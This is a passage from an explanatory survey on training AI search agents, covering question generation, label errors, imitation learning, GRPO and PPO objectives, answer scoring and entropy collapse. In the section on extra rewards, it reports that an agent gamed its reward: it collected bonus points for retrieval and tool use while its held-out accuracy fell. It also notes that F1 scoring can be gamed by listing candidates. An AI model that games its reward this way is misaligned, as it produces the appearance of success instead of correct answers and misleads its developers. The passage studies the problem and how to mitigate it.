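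To see whether this improves training, Deng and colleagues trained the same model by imitation on four sets of 3,000 recorded search sessions. Three sets came from existing datasets and averaged 30, 65 and 100 searches per question. The model trained on them answered 55.7%, 59.7% and 60.7% of BrowseComp correctly. The fourth set used the new questions, also averaging 100 searches, and the score was 63.9%. Longer sessions helped, though going from 65 to 100 searches added only one point, and the new questions added about three points at the same length. Each score comes from a single run of the test, so the size of that three-point gain is uncertain.

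### Wrong labels

A label is wrong if the recorded answer is false, if another answer fits equally well, or if the recorded evidence is incomplete. Training on such a question penalises good searches. Deng and colleagues had three annotators check 150 final questions, 50 from each of three groups, along with the unrepaired drafts of those that had needed repair:

| Questions | Recorded answer correct | No other answer fits |
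|---|---|---|
| Accepted without repair | 96% | 94% |
| Solved too quickly, before repair | 98% | 96% |
| Solved too quickly, after repair | 94% | 92% |
| Unsolved, before repair | 88% | 72% |
| Unsolved, after repair | 94% | 90% |

More than a quarter of the sampled drafts that the strong agent failed to solve had another possible answer. A developer who kept only the questions that strong models fail would therefore collect many faulty ones. Making easy questions vaguer lowered accuracy by four points, which is only two questions in a group of 50. The unsolved group includes only drafts that were successfully repaired. Repair led to a correct solution for 40% of all unsolved drafts.

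Chroma's automatic checks agreed with human judgement on 84.4% of 256 web tasks, 93% of 100 finance tasks and 87.5% of 200 email tasks.

Incomplete evidence is harder to notice. In the company filings, more than one passage supported 67% of the clues, since a revenue figure in one report often reappears in another. If the label listed only the passage the writer had used, an agent that found the same figure elsewhere would get no credit. Chroma therefore searched for all the passages that supported each clue and added them to the label.

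Huang and colleagues' records have a similar gap. One of their questions asks where the historian Robert Rosenstone has been a professor since 1966. An agent found an introductory passage that identified Rosenstone and named the California Institute of Technology, which was enough to answer correctly. The agent received half credit for evidence because it had not retrieved a separate passage about his career.

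### From easy questions to hard ones

A model that cannot yet search well will fail every attempt at a four-hop question and learn nothing from it. Chroma therefore trained Context-1 in two phases, first on mostly low-hop questions and then on mostly high-hop ones.

Liu and colleagues instead raised the limits on the search. Their model could use at most 50 turns at first, then 75 and finally 100, while the maximum length of its working text doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. During training, its average number of tool calls rose from about 11 to more than 16. They also made their questions easier than BrowseComp's, because most open models at the time got fewer than 20% of those right.

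Both schedules are plausible, but neither Chroma nor Liu and colleagues compare their schedule with training that mixes all difficulties or keeps the limits fixed. The number of hops is also only a rough guide to difficulty, since a four-hop question with a shortcut may be easier than a two-hop question without one. Deng and colleagues' measurements, such as how soon the answer first appears, would probably sort questions by difficulty better, but they require a strong model to attempt each question first.

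### Puzzles and real requests

In one of Deng and colleagues' repaired examples, the searcher has to name the director of a film released in the year that "a certain country" shot down an aircraft. The digits of the film's running time in minutes add up to a multiple of five. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely ask such questions but argue that an agent needs them in order to search better than people do.

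Chroma considers the narrow range of its questions a key limitation. Its tasks spell out every criterion and have one answer. People often leave criteria out, and the agent must work out what they would find useful. They may also want everything that matches a description, such as every company filing that mentions supply chain disruption in a given quarter, so the agent must judge when its list is complete. Chroma also wants questions that have no satisfactory answer, so that an agent can learn to recognise them.

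The skills carry over to some extent. Context-1 trained on no emails, but it scored 0.92 on Chroma's email tasks, compared with 0.75 for the model it started from. But the same kind of pipeline wrote those tasks, so the result shows that the training works on a new subject and is only weak evidence that it works on new kinds of request. WideSearch is a better test because it asks for many items at once. Deng and colleagues trained models of three sizes on their single-answer puzzles, and the models gained between 4.6 and 11.8 points on WideSearch, compared with between 17.8 and 21.2 on BrowseComp, whose questions resemble the training data.

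## Training by imitation

Given an environment and a set of questions, the quickest way to train a search agent is to have it imitate recorded searches. A stronger model, the teacher, works through the questions while the harness records every step. A filter removes the poor attempts, and a smaller model, the student, learns to reproduce what the teacher wrote in the rest. This method is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

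The student runs no searches during this training. It receives a recording up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training makes the teacher's actual next token more likely. *MemRetriever* (2026), a project that trains a model to search long-term memory, gives the standard quantity to minimise:

loss = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here x is the input, y_t is the t-th token in the recording, and π is the probability that the student gives that token. As in Search-R1, the loss leaves out retrieved text. For example, *HYWE* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a web agent only on the model's own turns.

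Suppose that in a recording of the Burma question, a search has returned the passage on Naratheinkha and the teacher's next query is "Naratheinkha father". The word "father" adds 2.3 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.1, but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. Every word of every query adds to the loss in this way, so one recording provides many small corrections, whereas an outcome reward provides one score for the whole attempt.

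### Recording the teacher

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a family of open research agents on about 8,000 generated tasks, with Tongyi DeepResearch as the teacher. The teacher attempted each task five times, with a limit of 100 turns, and a program scored the results. On tasks with checkable answers, only a perfect score counted. After a failure, the teacher could try three more times with an itemised account of what had gone wrong added to its prompt. It eventually solved 5,070 of the 5,934 tasks with checkable answers, which produced 19,435 trajectories. Xie and colleagues saved the other 864 for reinforcement learning because there was no successful attempt to imitate. Human checkers inspected 100 trajectories and found the final answer correct in every one.

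Hints are risky because the student never sees them. If a hint told the teacher to look at Narathu, the teacher might search for his dynasty before any passage had named him, and a student that copied this would learn to search for names it had not found. Cai and colleagues face the same problem because a controller guides their recording agent through each task. They use a reviewing model to rewrite the steps that reveal this guidance, without changing the facts or decisions. After filtering, they kept 3,735 trajectories from 25,662 attempted tasks.

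*OpenSeeker* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also gave the teacher and student different text, but in a safer way. The teacher received the latest search result in full and only summaries of the earlier ones, which kept its working text short and its decisions better informed. The full results were restored for training, so the student had all the information behind each decision but had to learn to find the useful part. Du and colleagues compared whole datasets, so their results do not show how much restoring the full results contributed.

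### Which recordings to keep

A filter could simply keep every attempt that ended well and discard the rest. Chroma did something more elaborate for Context-1, which returns documents instead of answers. It recorded large models such as Kimi K2.5 and measured two things in each recording. Trajectory recall is the share of the needed passages that the agent saw at any point. Output recall is the share that it included in its final list. If the Burma question needs three passages, the rules work out as follows:

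| Needed passages seen | Needed passages returned | Trajectory recall | Output recall | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% | Keep |
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% | Keep some |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | Keep very few |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 33% | Discard |

Chroma keeps recordings with more than 50% trajectory recall and 40% output recall. Below those levels, it keeps fewer as recall falls, and at most 5% of those with zero recall. It discards every recording in which the teacher searched well but chose badly, because the student would learn to find the right passages and then leave them out. When several recordings of one question have high output recall, Chroma keeps only one, so that easy questions do not dominate the data. It also removes malformed output.

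A failed search can still contain correctly written tool calls, a sensible division of the question into parts, and good decisions about which passages to drop. Chroma also cites an earlier study, *Shape of Thought*, in which recordings from a more capable model helped a student model even when every one ended in a wrong answer. Failures also show the student long searches and cases where giving up may be right.

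Chroma calls the zero-recall recordings "negative examples", but the imitation loss makes the actions in them more likely, just as it does for successful searches. That is a good reason to include very few failed searches.

### How far imitation alone goes

Du and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model once, on 11,700 recordings, with no reinforcement learning. It scored 29.5% on a 200-question sample of BrowseComp and 48.4% on BrowseComp-ZH, a similar test in Chinese. Tongyi DeepResearch, which has the same size and went through further pre-training, imitation and reinforcement learning, scored 43.4% and 46.7%. Du and colleagues also collected the scores of three other agents of about this size, before and after reinforcement learning:

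| Agent | BrowseComp, imitation only | BrowseComp, with reinforcement learning | BrowseComp-ZH, imitation only | BrowseComp-ZH, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-32B | 10.6% | 13.0% | 13.8% | 17.0% |
| DeepDive-32B | 9.5% | 15.3% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| WebSailor-V2-30B | 24.4% | 35.3% | 28.3% | 44.1% |

Reinforcement learning helped all three, but the choice of recordings and starting model made a larger difference. MiroThinker was trained on 147,000 recordings, over twelve times as many as OpenSeeker, but scored about a third as high on BrowseComp.

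Later imitation-only agents did much better with fewer parameters. Pang and colleagues report that their 9-billion-parameter Glasseek model averaged 55.5% over three runs on 200 BrowseComp questions after imitation alone. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 61.6%. The untrained model had scored 18.3% on the full test. The gain was much smaller on tests less like the training questions. The score rose only from 60.2% to 63.1% on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and from 28.8% to 34.2% on Seal-0, where search results conflict or mislead.

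Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their 2-billion-parameter model, trained by imitation alone, matched much larger systems on some fact-finding tests but fell far behind on tests that require long reports. Imitation raised most of their 35-billion-parameter model's fact-finding scores but lowered its report-writing scores. It also lowered the model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed corpus. That test allows only a search tool, and the model kept calling other tools it had used in training.

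In some of the best evidence for imitation, its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. *Harness-Search* (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model to imitate only 1,132 GPT-5.5 responses, and the model beat *Harness-1*, which used both imitation and reinforcement learning, on every reported measure. But the two agents ran in different harnesses, and *Harness-Search* divides the work among several roles. In the *Harness-Search* harness, imitation raised recall by 1.2 to 13.2 points over the untrained model.

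### Training on single steps

Recorded searches can also support a form of reinforcement learning. Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, SWiRL (step-wise reinforcement learning), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*. They had Gemma 2, an open 27-billion-parameter model from Google, attempt 10,000 HotpotQA questions five times each, then split each attempt into its separate actions. An attempt at the Burma question with two searches and an answer becomes three training examples, one for each action, containing everything up to that action.

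During training, the model writes its own next action for a recorded situation, and a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scores how sensible the action is. The harness does not run the new query, so search engine delays do not slow training. The method also needs no reference answers. An attempt that ends with the wrong dynasty still provides two useful examples if its searches were correct.

On samples of 300 questions, SWiRL raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 65% to 73% and on MuSiQue, a harder multi-hop test, from 45% to 50%. It also raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65% to 76%, although the training had involved only search. The trained model beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had been its judge, on two of the tests, so it had learned to do more than copy that model.

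Goldie and colleagues also compared ways of filtering the recordings. SWiRL worked best when they removed attempts containing any unreasonable step but kept those with wrong answers. Also requiring correct answers usually lowered the scores. Plain imitation needed recordings with correct answers, and even with them the student did worse than the untrained model. Using recordings from Gemini 1.5 Pro did not improve this result.

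That result seems to contradict both Chroma's decision to keep failures and the large gains in other projects, but the settings differ. Chroma used imitation to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, which could later correct bad habits. Goldie and colleagues mostly had the model imitate its own attempts, which were at most five steps long, so it probably had little new to learn. A model can learn more from recordings of a strong teacher that contain dozens of searches.

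Like imitation, SWiRL is limited to training the model on situations in the recordings, and the model never receives the results of a new query it writes. If a better query would lead to a situation that the recordings don't contain, training cannot teach the model what to do next.

### Self-distillation

In distillation, a model learns from another model's output. In self-distillation, it learns from its own output, so it doesn't need a stronger teacher. In *DeepSearch-World*, Geng, He and colleagues (2026) built an environment with 420,000 multi-hop questions and with search and page-reading tools that always return the same results for the same request. The model attempts questions, a filter selects good attempts, and the model trains on these mixed with other data. The improved model then repeats the cycle with more questions.

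Each round can produce better recordings because the model that makes them has improved. Unlike reinforcement learning, the method does not make the actions in failed attempts less likely. The model must also succeed sometimes, because a question it always fails adds nothing to the data.

The resulting 9-billion-parameter model scored 31.2% on BrowseComp and 61.5% on GAIA. QUEST's 9-billion-parameter model, which had a strong teacher, scored 45.4% and 78.6%. The projects used different questions and harnesses, so the difference may not come from the teacher alone.

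Huang and colleagues use the term "self-distillation" differently. In their on-policy method, the model makes predictions with extra information, such as a reference solution, and the same model is trained to match those predictions without it. The training signal applies to each token, so it can show which part of an attempt was good.

### Whether to imitate first

Most of the agents above are trained by imitation before reinforcement learning, mainly because reinforcement learning can only improve on attempts that a program can run and score. A model that writes broken tool calls gets the same low reward every time and learns nothing. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* (2026) needed imitation for this reason. *MemRetriever* adds that once a model has learned the format, reinforcement learning can focus on improving its decisions.

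A small warm-up may teach a model only the format. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) first trained the model on 600 of its own attempts, all correct and properly formatted. The model learned the required sequence of steps, but its scores did not consistently improve.

Imitation also takes relatively little compute and is fairly predictable. Pang and colleagues used about 240 GPU-hours for imitation and about 1,536 for reinforcement learning. The figure for imitation leaves out the compute needed to run the teacher, which may be considerable for long searches, but a developer only has to run the teacher once and can reuse the recordings.

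A student trained by imitation can outperform its teacher, although the main argument against imitation, made in *What Broke & Why*, is that the student can at best match the teacher. QUEST's 9-billion-parameter student beat its 30-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 43.4% on BrowseComp and 70.9% on GAIA. The student started from a newer model, and its BrowseComp score comes from a sample of 130 questions. But it also learned from a filtered selection of the teacher's work, including successes that had taken several attempts and a hint. A student that imitates only its teacher's best attempts can do better than the teacher does on average.

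The limit still applies to behaviour that the teacher never shows. Recordings cannot teach the student to solve the 864 tasks that QUEST's teacher failed, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a chance success and make it more common. Imitation can also make a model dependent on the tools and habits in its recordings, as the drop on BrowseComp-Plus suggests.

Search-R1 and ReSearch, both published in March 2025, skipped imitation. Their success shows that this warm-up is optional when the format is simple, as in Search-R1, where the model only has to put a query or an answer between tags. With the more complicated search programs of Kim and colleagues, brief imitation of corrected attempts added one to three points.

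*SearchMaster* (2026) describes a way to get questions and scores without a stronger model. One model writes questions from documents and then tries to answer them, while a frozen copy of the original model scores the answers. Reinforcement learning trains the model on both writing and answering questions.

Neither imitation nor reinforcement learning may be enough if the starting model is weak. In *CAFE* (2026), an older 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, 5.3% after imitation and 6.8% after standard reinforcement learning.

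## Reinforcement learning from the final answer

The simplest reward for reinforcement learning scores only the final answer. The developer needs questions with known answers and a way to compare the model's answers with them, but nobody has to judge the searches. Useful queries appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so training over many questions makes them more common.

### From scores to an update

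For Search-R1, Jin and colleagues state the goal as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a question, y is an attempt at it, r(x, y) is the score of the answer, and E is the average over questions and over the attempts the policy π would make. The second term is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. β sets the size of the penalty. Search-R1 uses a β of 0.001, so the score outweighs the penalty.

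Training requires finding which small change to the model's weights would raise the average score. This can't be found by tracing the score back through the attempt, because the attempt includes calls to a search engine and the score jumps from 0 to 1. The usual method instead uses the probability of each attempt, p(y). The average score is the sum of p(y) · r(y) over all possible attempts, and a change in the weights affects only p(y). The slope of p(y) equals p(y) times the slope of log p(y), so the slope of the average score is the average of r(y) times the slope of log p(y). A handful of sampled attempts gives an estimate of this average.

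An attempt's probability is a long product. It contains the probability of every token the model wrote, and the probability that the retriever returned each set of passages. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The retriever's part does not depend on the model's weights, so its slope is zero and it drops out. Only the model's own tokens remain:

update = average over attempts of r(y) · Σ slope of log π(y_t | everything before it)

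The training program samples some attempts, scores their answers, and raises the probability of the model's own tokens in proportion to the score.

This version is noisy, and it never directly discourages a failed attempt, whose score of 0 cancels its whole contribution. Replacing the score with an advantage fixes both problems. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same question and compares each with the group:

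A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model tries the Burma question five times and scores 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.55, so each success gets an advantage of +1.10 and each failure gets −0.73. With only one success, that attempt would get +1.79 and the failures −0.45, so a rare success receives a stronger push. Five identical scores, such as five zeros, give no update. (The program adds a tiny number to the standard deviation so that it never divides by zero.)

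Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If one of the two successful attempts began with a useless search for "Burma history", training reinforces that query as strongly as the later search for "Naratheinkha father". The error cancels out only because useless queries also appear in many failed attempts. This weak credit assignment is the main drawback of scoring only the final answer, and it gets worse as searches get longer.

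### The full GRPO objective

Two refinements turn this rule into the objective that search agents train on. One is a limit on how far each token can move, and the other is the mask. For a group of G attempts at one question, the objective is

(1/G) Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ_t m_(i,t) · min[ρ_(i,t) · A_i, clip(ρ_(i,t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The mask m_(i,t) is 1 if the model wrote token t of attempt i and 0 if the token came from a retrieved passage. n_i is the number of tokens the model wrote in that attempt. The ratio ρ_(i,t) is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and Search-R1 sets ε to 0.2. The KL term uses the same mask.

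Generating attempts is the slow part of training, so the program often takes several small steps on one batch. The limit keeps a lucky or unlucky batch from changing the model very much over those steps. Suppose that in a successful attempt the model gave "father" a probability of 0.30 when it wrote "Naratheinkha father". Training raises that probability, but once it reaches 0.36 the ratio is 1.2, the term stops growing, and the batch no longer pushes the probability up. In a failed attempt, the downward push stops at 0.24.

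The divisions in these formulas have side effects. Dividing by n_i spreads the penalty for a failed attempt over its tokens, so longer failures are penalized less per token. Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences look large. Scores of 0.02, 0.02, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages, +1.10 and −0.73, as scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation and changes the length averaging. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) adopted it while training a 4-billion-parameter search agent on a setup much like Search-R1's. Verma reports cleaner updates, but made two other changes at the same time.

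### Masking the retrieved text

Without the mask, the formula treats retrieved passages as though the model had written them. Training would make the model more likely to generate the passage on Naratheinkha after a successful attempt at the Burma question and less likely to after a failed one, even if the passage was accurate and the mistake came later. Passages usually take up far more of an attempt than queries do, so much of the update would come from text the model didn't write.

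Jin and colleagues trained each of two models with and without the mask and averaged exact-match accuracy over seven tests. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without it. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 30.3% with it and 26.2% without. The smaller model did slightly better without the mask on two of the hardest multi-hop tests, but on one of them, Bamboogle, the difference was two questions out of 125.

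Masking is easy to get wrong because the mask has to line up exactly with the tokens. Verma recommends building the mask piece by piece as the harness assembles the attempt, and having the program stop if the mask and the token sequence differ in length or if the mask includes no model-written tokens. A model trained with a broken mask starts reciting its search results while its accuracy on unseen questions falls.

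### PPO and GRPO

GRPO takes its limit on each step from an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO uses a critic instead of a group average. The critic is a second neural network that predicts the final score from the attempt so far. With Jin and colleagues' settings, a token's advantage is the final score minus the critic's prediction just before that token. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 at the start of the Burma question and 0.9 once a passage has named both Narathu and his dynasty. If the attempt succeeds, the first query's tokens get an advantage of about 0.7 and the final answer's tokens about 0.1. An accurate critic can thus give more credit to the early steps that made success likely, which GRPO cannot do. But the critic is usually about as large as the policy and needs its own training.

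Jin and colleagues trained four models with each method for 500 steps:

| Starting model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, not trained to follow instructions | 43.1% | 35.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, not trained to follow instructions | 30.3% | 31.2% |
| 3 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions | 32.5% | 33.6% |

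GRPO learned faster in every case, since PPO's critic needs a warm-up before its predictions are useful. GRPO's reward later collapsed while PPO's stayed stable, so Jin and colleagues recommend PPO. The final scores were more mixed, with GRPO about a point ahead on three of the four models and eight points behind on the other. When a run collapsed, Jin and colleagues tested the last version saved before the collapse, so the GRPO scores are those a developer would get by monitoring the run and stopping in time.

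They also varied the number of attempts per question with the 7-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Training with groups of one, three and five attempts gave scores of 41.0%, 36.3% and 35.0%. A single attempt has nothing to be compared with, so the method reduces to REINFORCE, a much older algorithm without a group baseline. Training with larger groups was faster but more likely to collapse. It is odd that REINFORCE did best, and the result comes from one model on one set of questions, so it is weak evidence for abandoning groups. It suggests that GRPO scored lower here because training collapsed, not because its baseline was poor.

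Most later projects have still chosen GRPO or a variant and treated the collapse as a separate problem. The memory GRPO saves matters a good deal to anyone training on a few processors.

### Scoring the answer

The reward has to come from a comparison between the model's answer and the recorded one, and each way of comparing them fails on some answers. Search-R1 uses exact match, which gives 1 if the two strings are the same and 0 otherwise. A looser version accepts any answer that contains the recorded one. The F1 score measures shared words. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

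F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If the recorded answer to the Burma question is "Pagan", the scores come out like this:

| Model's answer | Exact match | Contains the reference | F1 | Actually correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pagan | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Pagan dynasty | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Bagan (another spelling) | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Pagan or Toungoo | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | No, it hedges |
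| Toungoo | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | No |

Exact match is hard to game because the model gets credit only for producing the right string. However, it gives no credit for correct answers in the wrong form, and the model learns to give the shortest likely wording. It also produces many groups in which all the scores are equal, and the model learns nothing from these. As the model improves, more of the easy questions get five ones, while the hard ones still get five zeros.

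F1 keeps more groups useful because two wrong answers can get different scores. Verma's agent had stopped improving with a reward for correctness alone. Switching to F1 helped it improve again, and Verma considers this the most important of three changes made together. But F1 also gives credit to answers that are simply wrong. If the reference is "Sithu II", the answer "Sithu I" names a different king and still scores 0.5. A model can also get partial credit by listing several candidates. Accepting any answer that contains the reference would be worse, because a long enough list would get full marks.

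A second language model can act as judge and recognise that "Bagan" and "Pagan" are the same place. In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this method with exact match at test time. Their 7-billion-parameter agent scored 43.5% on HotpotQA by exact match and 63.6% with GPT-4o mini as judge, and 22.3% and 33.4% on MuSiQue. Either exact match rejects many good answers or the judge accepts some bad ones, and probably both happen. Using a judge in training adds a model call to every attempt, and with enough training the policy may learn phrasings that the judge accepts too easily. Jin and colleagues avoided trained reward models because they require extra computation and because language models are sensitive to the exact form of the reward in large-scale training.

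### Paying for format

Some developers add a small reward for correctly formatted attempts to help a model that rarely gets anything right at first. Chen and colleagues reward an attempt with its F1 score, or with 0.1 if that score is zero but the tags and the answer box are correct. They trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters this way on 19,938 MuSiQue questions.

In a group without any correct answers, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the 0.1 points for good formatting. If three attempts are well formatted and two are not, the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +0.73 and −1.10. Training then reinforces the format as strongly as it would a correct answer. This is useful early on, because the model learns to write valid queries before it can answer anything. Once one attempt in the group succeeds, its much higher score has the most effect on the advantages.

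R1-Searcher, by Song and colleagues, trains the model in two stages. The first rewards only the search format, and the answer starts to count toward the reward in the second. Jin and colleagues used no format reward because their models followed the tag format well enough without one.

Format rewards are risky if they stay large. Verma describes runs in which the format score reached its maximum while accuracy stayed at zero, and advises rewarding format only when the answer is also correct.

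### How searching develops

Jin and colleagues found that during the first 100 steps of training, the 7-billion-parameter model's attempts became much shorter while the reward rose only slightly. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, and it was learning to drop filler and keep to the task. Attempts then grew longer as the model searched more often and more passages entered the text. The reward rose sharply as this happened, and the length then levelled off. A developer who saw only the first 100 steps might conclude that the model was giving up on search.

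Models already trained to follow instructions started with higher training reward and learned faster, but the others caught up. Larger models did better throughout. Among models without instruction training, the average share of exact answers rose from 30.3% at 3 billion parameters to 43.1% at 7 billion and 47.9% at 14 billion.

The basic result also holds with a different model. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the Search-R1 setup with Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using GRPO with four attempts per question and exact match as the reward. Accuracy on 300 held-out questions rose from 25.1% to 41.7%. With so few questions, the final figure could be off by about six points either way, but the gain is much larger.

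### Entropy collapse

Falling entropy probably explains the collapse that Jin and colleagues saw with GRPO. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.06. Reinforcement learning lowers entropy by design, since it makes successful choices more likely and the alternatives less likely. If entropy falls too far, the model sends the same query in every attempt at a question. All the attempts then get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model can no longer discover anything better. In Verma's first long run with a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled.

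The clip in GRPO can make this worse because it holds back rare choices more than common ones. A word with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, so a rare but useful query can gain very little from one batch. A word with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the limit, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1.

Verma first tried the obvious remedies for entropy collapse on the search agent. No entropy bonus worked for a whole run, because a small one didn't prevent the collapse and a large one led the model to write noise. Raising the upper clip from 0.2 to 0.28, so that the probability of rare words could grow faster, only delayed the collapse. Clip-Cov finally worked. It finds the few tokens where the model is most strongly reinforcing a choice it already favours and leaves them out of the update. Entropy then swung up and down before settling into a slow decline, and was still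 about 0.64 after 750 steps. These runs changed other settings too, and Verma did not repeat them with different random seeds, so the ranking of remedies is suggestive at best.

Chroma ran into the same problem with Context-1 and solved it with CISPO (clipped importance-sampled policy optimisation). GRPO stops pushing a token altogether once its ratio passes the limit. CISPO caps the ratio but uses the capped value as a fixed multiplier:

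update = capped ρ_t · A · slope of log π(y_t)

Every token then still contributes to the gradient, including rare but important ones, such as those that reword a query or discard a passage. Chroma tried Dr. GRPO's loss and the higher upper clip before CISPO, which it found the most resistant to collapse and the quickest to learn from a given number of attempts. Chroma also discarded any group whose eight attempts had identical rewards. Training levelled off after about 230 steps. Context-1 is rewarded for the documents it returns, not for an answer, but CISPO works with either kind of reward.

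### When other rewards drown out the answer

An agent rewarded only for its final answer may learn bad search habits. Verma's agent, trained on F1 alone, sent large numbers of redundant queries and then collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. To discourage this, Verma's next reward added a bonus when the answer's words appeared in the retrieved passages and penalties for tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls.

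The agent learned to collect these extra points without answering correctly. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50, while the share of exact answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma's early tests used only about 36 questions per dataset, so the size of the fall is uncertain. At step 1,302 the run broke down completely. Verma suspected that attempts were hitting the length limit and doubled the limit, but the run broke down again at step 1,416.

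Verma multiplied all the extra terms by a gate, F1 · σ(F1), where σ is a smooth function that rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that the gaming stopped. Changing the weights of the extra terms would not have been enough, because some combination of them would still have given reward without a correct answer. The gate can't help a model that almost never answers correctly, because the gate is then almost always 0 and the model is back to a reward of zero.

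### When one attempt becomes several training samples

In Search-R1, the training program runs the search loop itself, so each attempt is one continuous record. Many developers would rather train inside the harness their product will use, where the record can break up. The harness may replace a long history with a summary or hand part of the job to a second agent. Splitting the same text into tokens again can also cause a break. In an example from He and colleagues, a model writes "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving", but when the harness sends the text back, the software splits it into "hav" and "ing". The token sequences no longer match, so the program has to start a new sample.

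Averaging over samples instead of attempts distorts the advantages when attempts break into different numbers of samples. Suppose a success with a reward of 1 breaks into three samples and a failure with a reward of 0 stays whole. The baseline is 0.5 when averaged over attempts, so the advantages before any rescaling are +0.5 and −0.5. Averaging over samples raises the baseline to 0.75, which gives the success only +0.25 and the failure −0.75 because of how the success happened to be formatted. If the program also averages the loss over samples, attempts that broke into more samples get more weight.

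He and colleagues argue for calculating both at the level of the attempt. They tested this on a coding agent, where only 36% of attempts stayed whole. The agent's best validation score was 38.2% with both corrections and 35.0% with neither. Correcting the advantages alone lowered it to 33.1%, and entropy grew faster, so a developer who makes only one of the corrections may end up worse off. They did not run the same comparison on a search agent, but the arithmetic is the same, and search agents that summarise their history will produce broken records just as often.

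### Warning signs in the training curves

The average reward is the curve that everyone watches, and it is often the last to show trouble. Verma lists others that tend to move earlier, with thresholds from runs on one or a few processors:

| Curve | Sign of trouble | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of groups with identical scores | Climbs towards 100% | Questions too easy or too hard, or attempts that have become copies of each other |
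| Entropy | Below 0.10 for about ten steps | Collapse |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Jumps, or passes about 0.5 | Gaming of the reward, or unstable updates |
| Searches per attempt | More than 1.5 times the usual number | The model is losing its search strategy |
| Malformed tool calls | Rising | Drift away from the trained format |
| Accuracy on held-out questions | Falls while the training reward rises | Gaming of the reward, a broken mask, or different prompt formats in training and testing |

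These numbers are starting points, and entropy in particular varies in scale by task. The most useful measure to add to the reward curve is the share of groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, because it shows whether a model has finished learning or has run out of useful questions. It helps to track the two kinds of group separately, since all-right groups call for harder questions and all-wrong groups call for easier ones.

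In four of Verma's experimental runs, the number of turns per attempt rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell, which is enough time to save the model and lower the learning rate. All four runs used variants of one failed reward scheme, so the same early warning may not appear before other kinds of failure.

Some training curves look alarming but are harmless. On a hard mathematics task, 70% of one model's training steps showed zero reward and zero loss, and Verma was ready to stop the run. Every attempt in those steps had failed, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

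Other stalls come from limits in the harness but look like a failure to learn. Verma's agent did badly on multi-hop questions because it ran out of turns before it could finish. When Verma raised the limit to four turns, accuracy on those questions rose by about 15 points. In another run, a recommended setting excluded every attempt that reached the length limit. Many good attempts were long, so this removed most of the batch and left too few attempts in each group to compare. The curves showed only a flat reward. Logging how many attempts end at a limit, and how many never reach the update, would have exposed both problems.

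## Rewards for individual searches

Suppose two attempts at the Burma question both end with the wrong answer, "Toungoo". One found the passages on Naratheinkha and on Narathu's dynasty and missed only the link between son and father. The other searched for three versions of "Burma history" and found nothing useful. An outcome reward gives both zero. If every other attempt in the group also fails, the model learns nothing from the better search. If another attempt succeeds, training discourages the good queries as strongly as the useless ones.

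A retrieval reward scores the evidence that searches return, so it can distinguish attempts that found useful evidence from those that didn't. The developer has to decide what counts as progress and which of the model's tokens should get credit. According to *KnowGPO* (2026), most search agents are still trained only on a single right-or-wrong score at the end.

### How outcome rewards can discourage good searches

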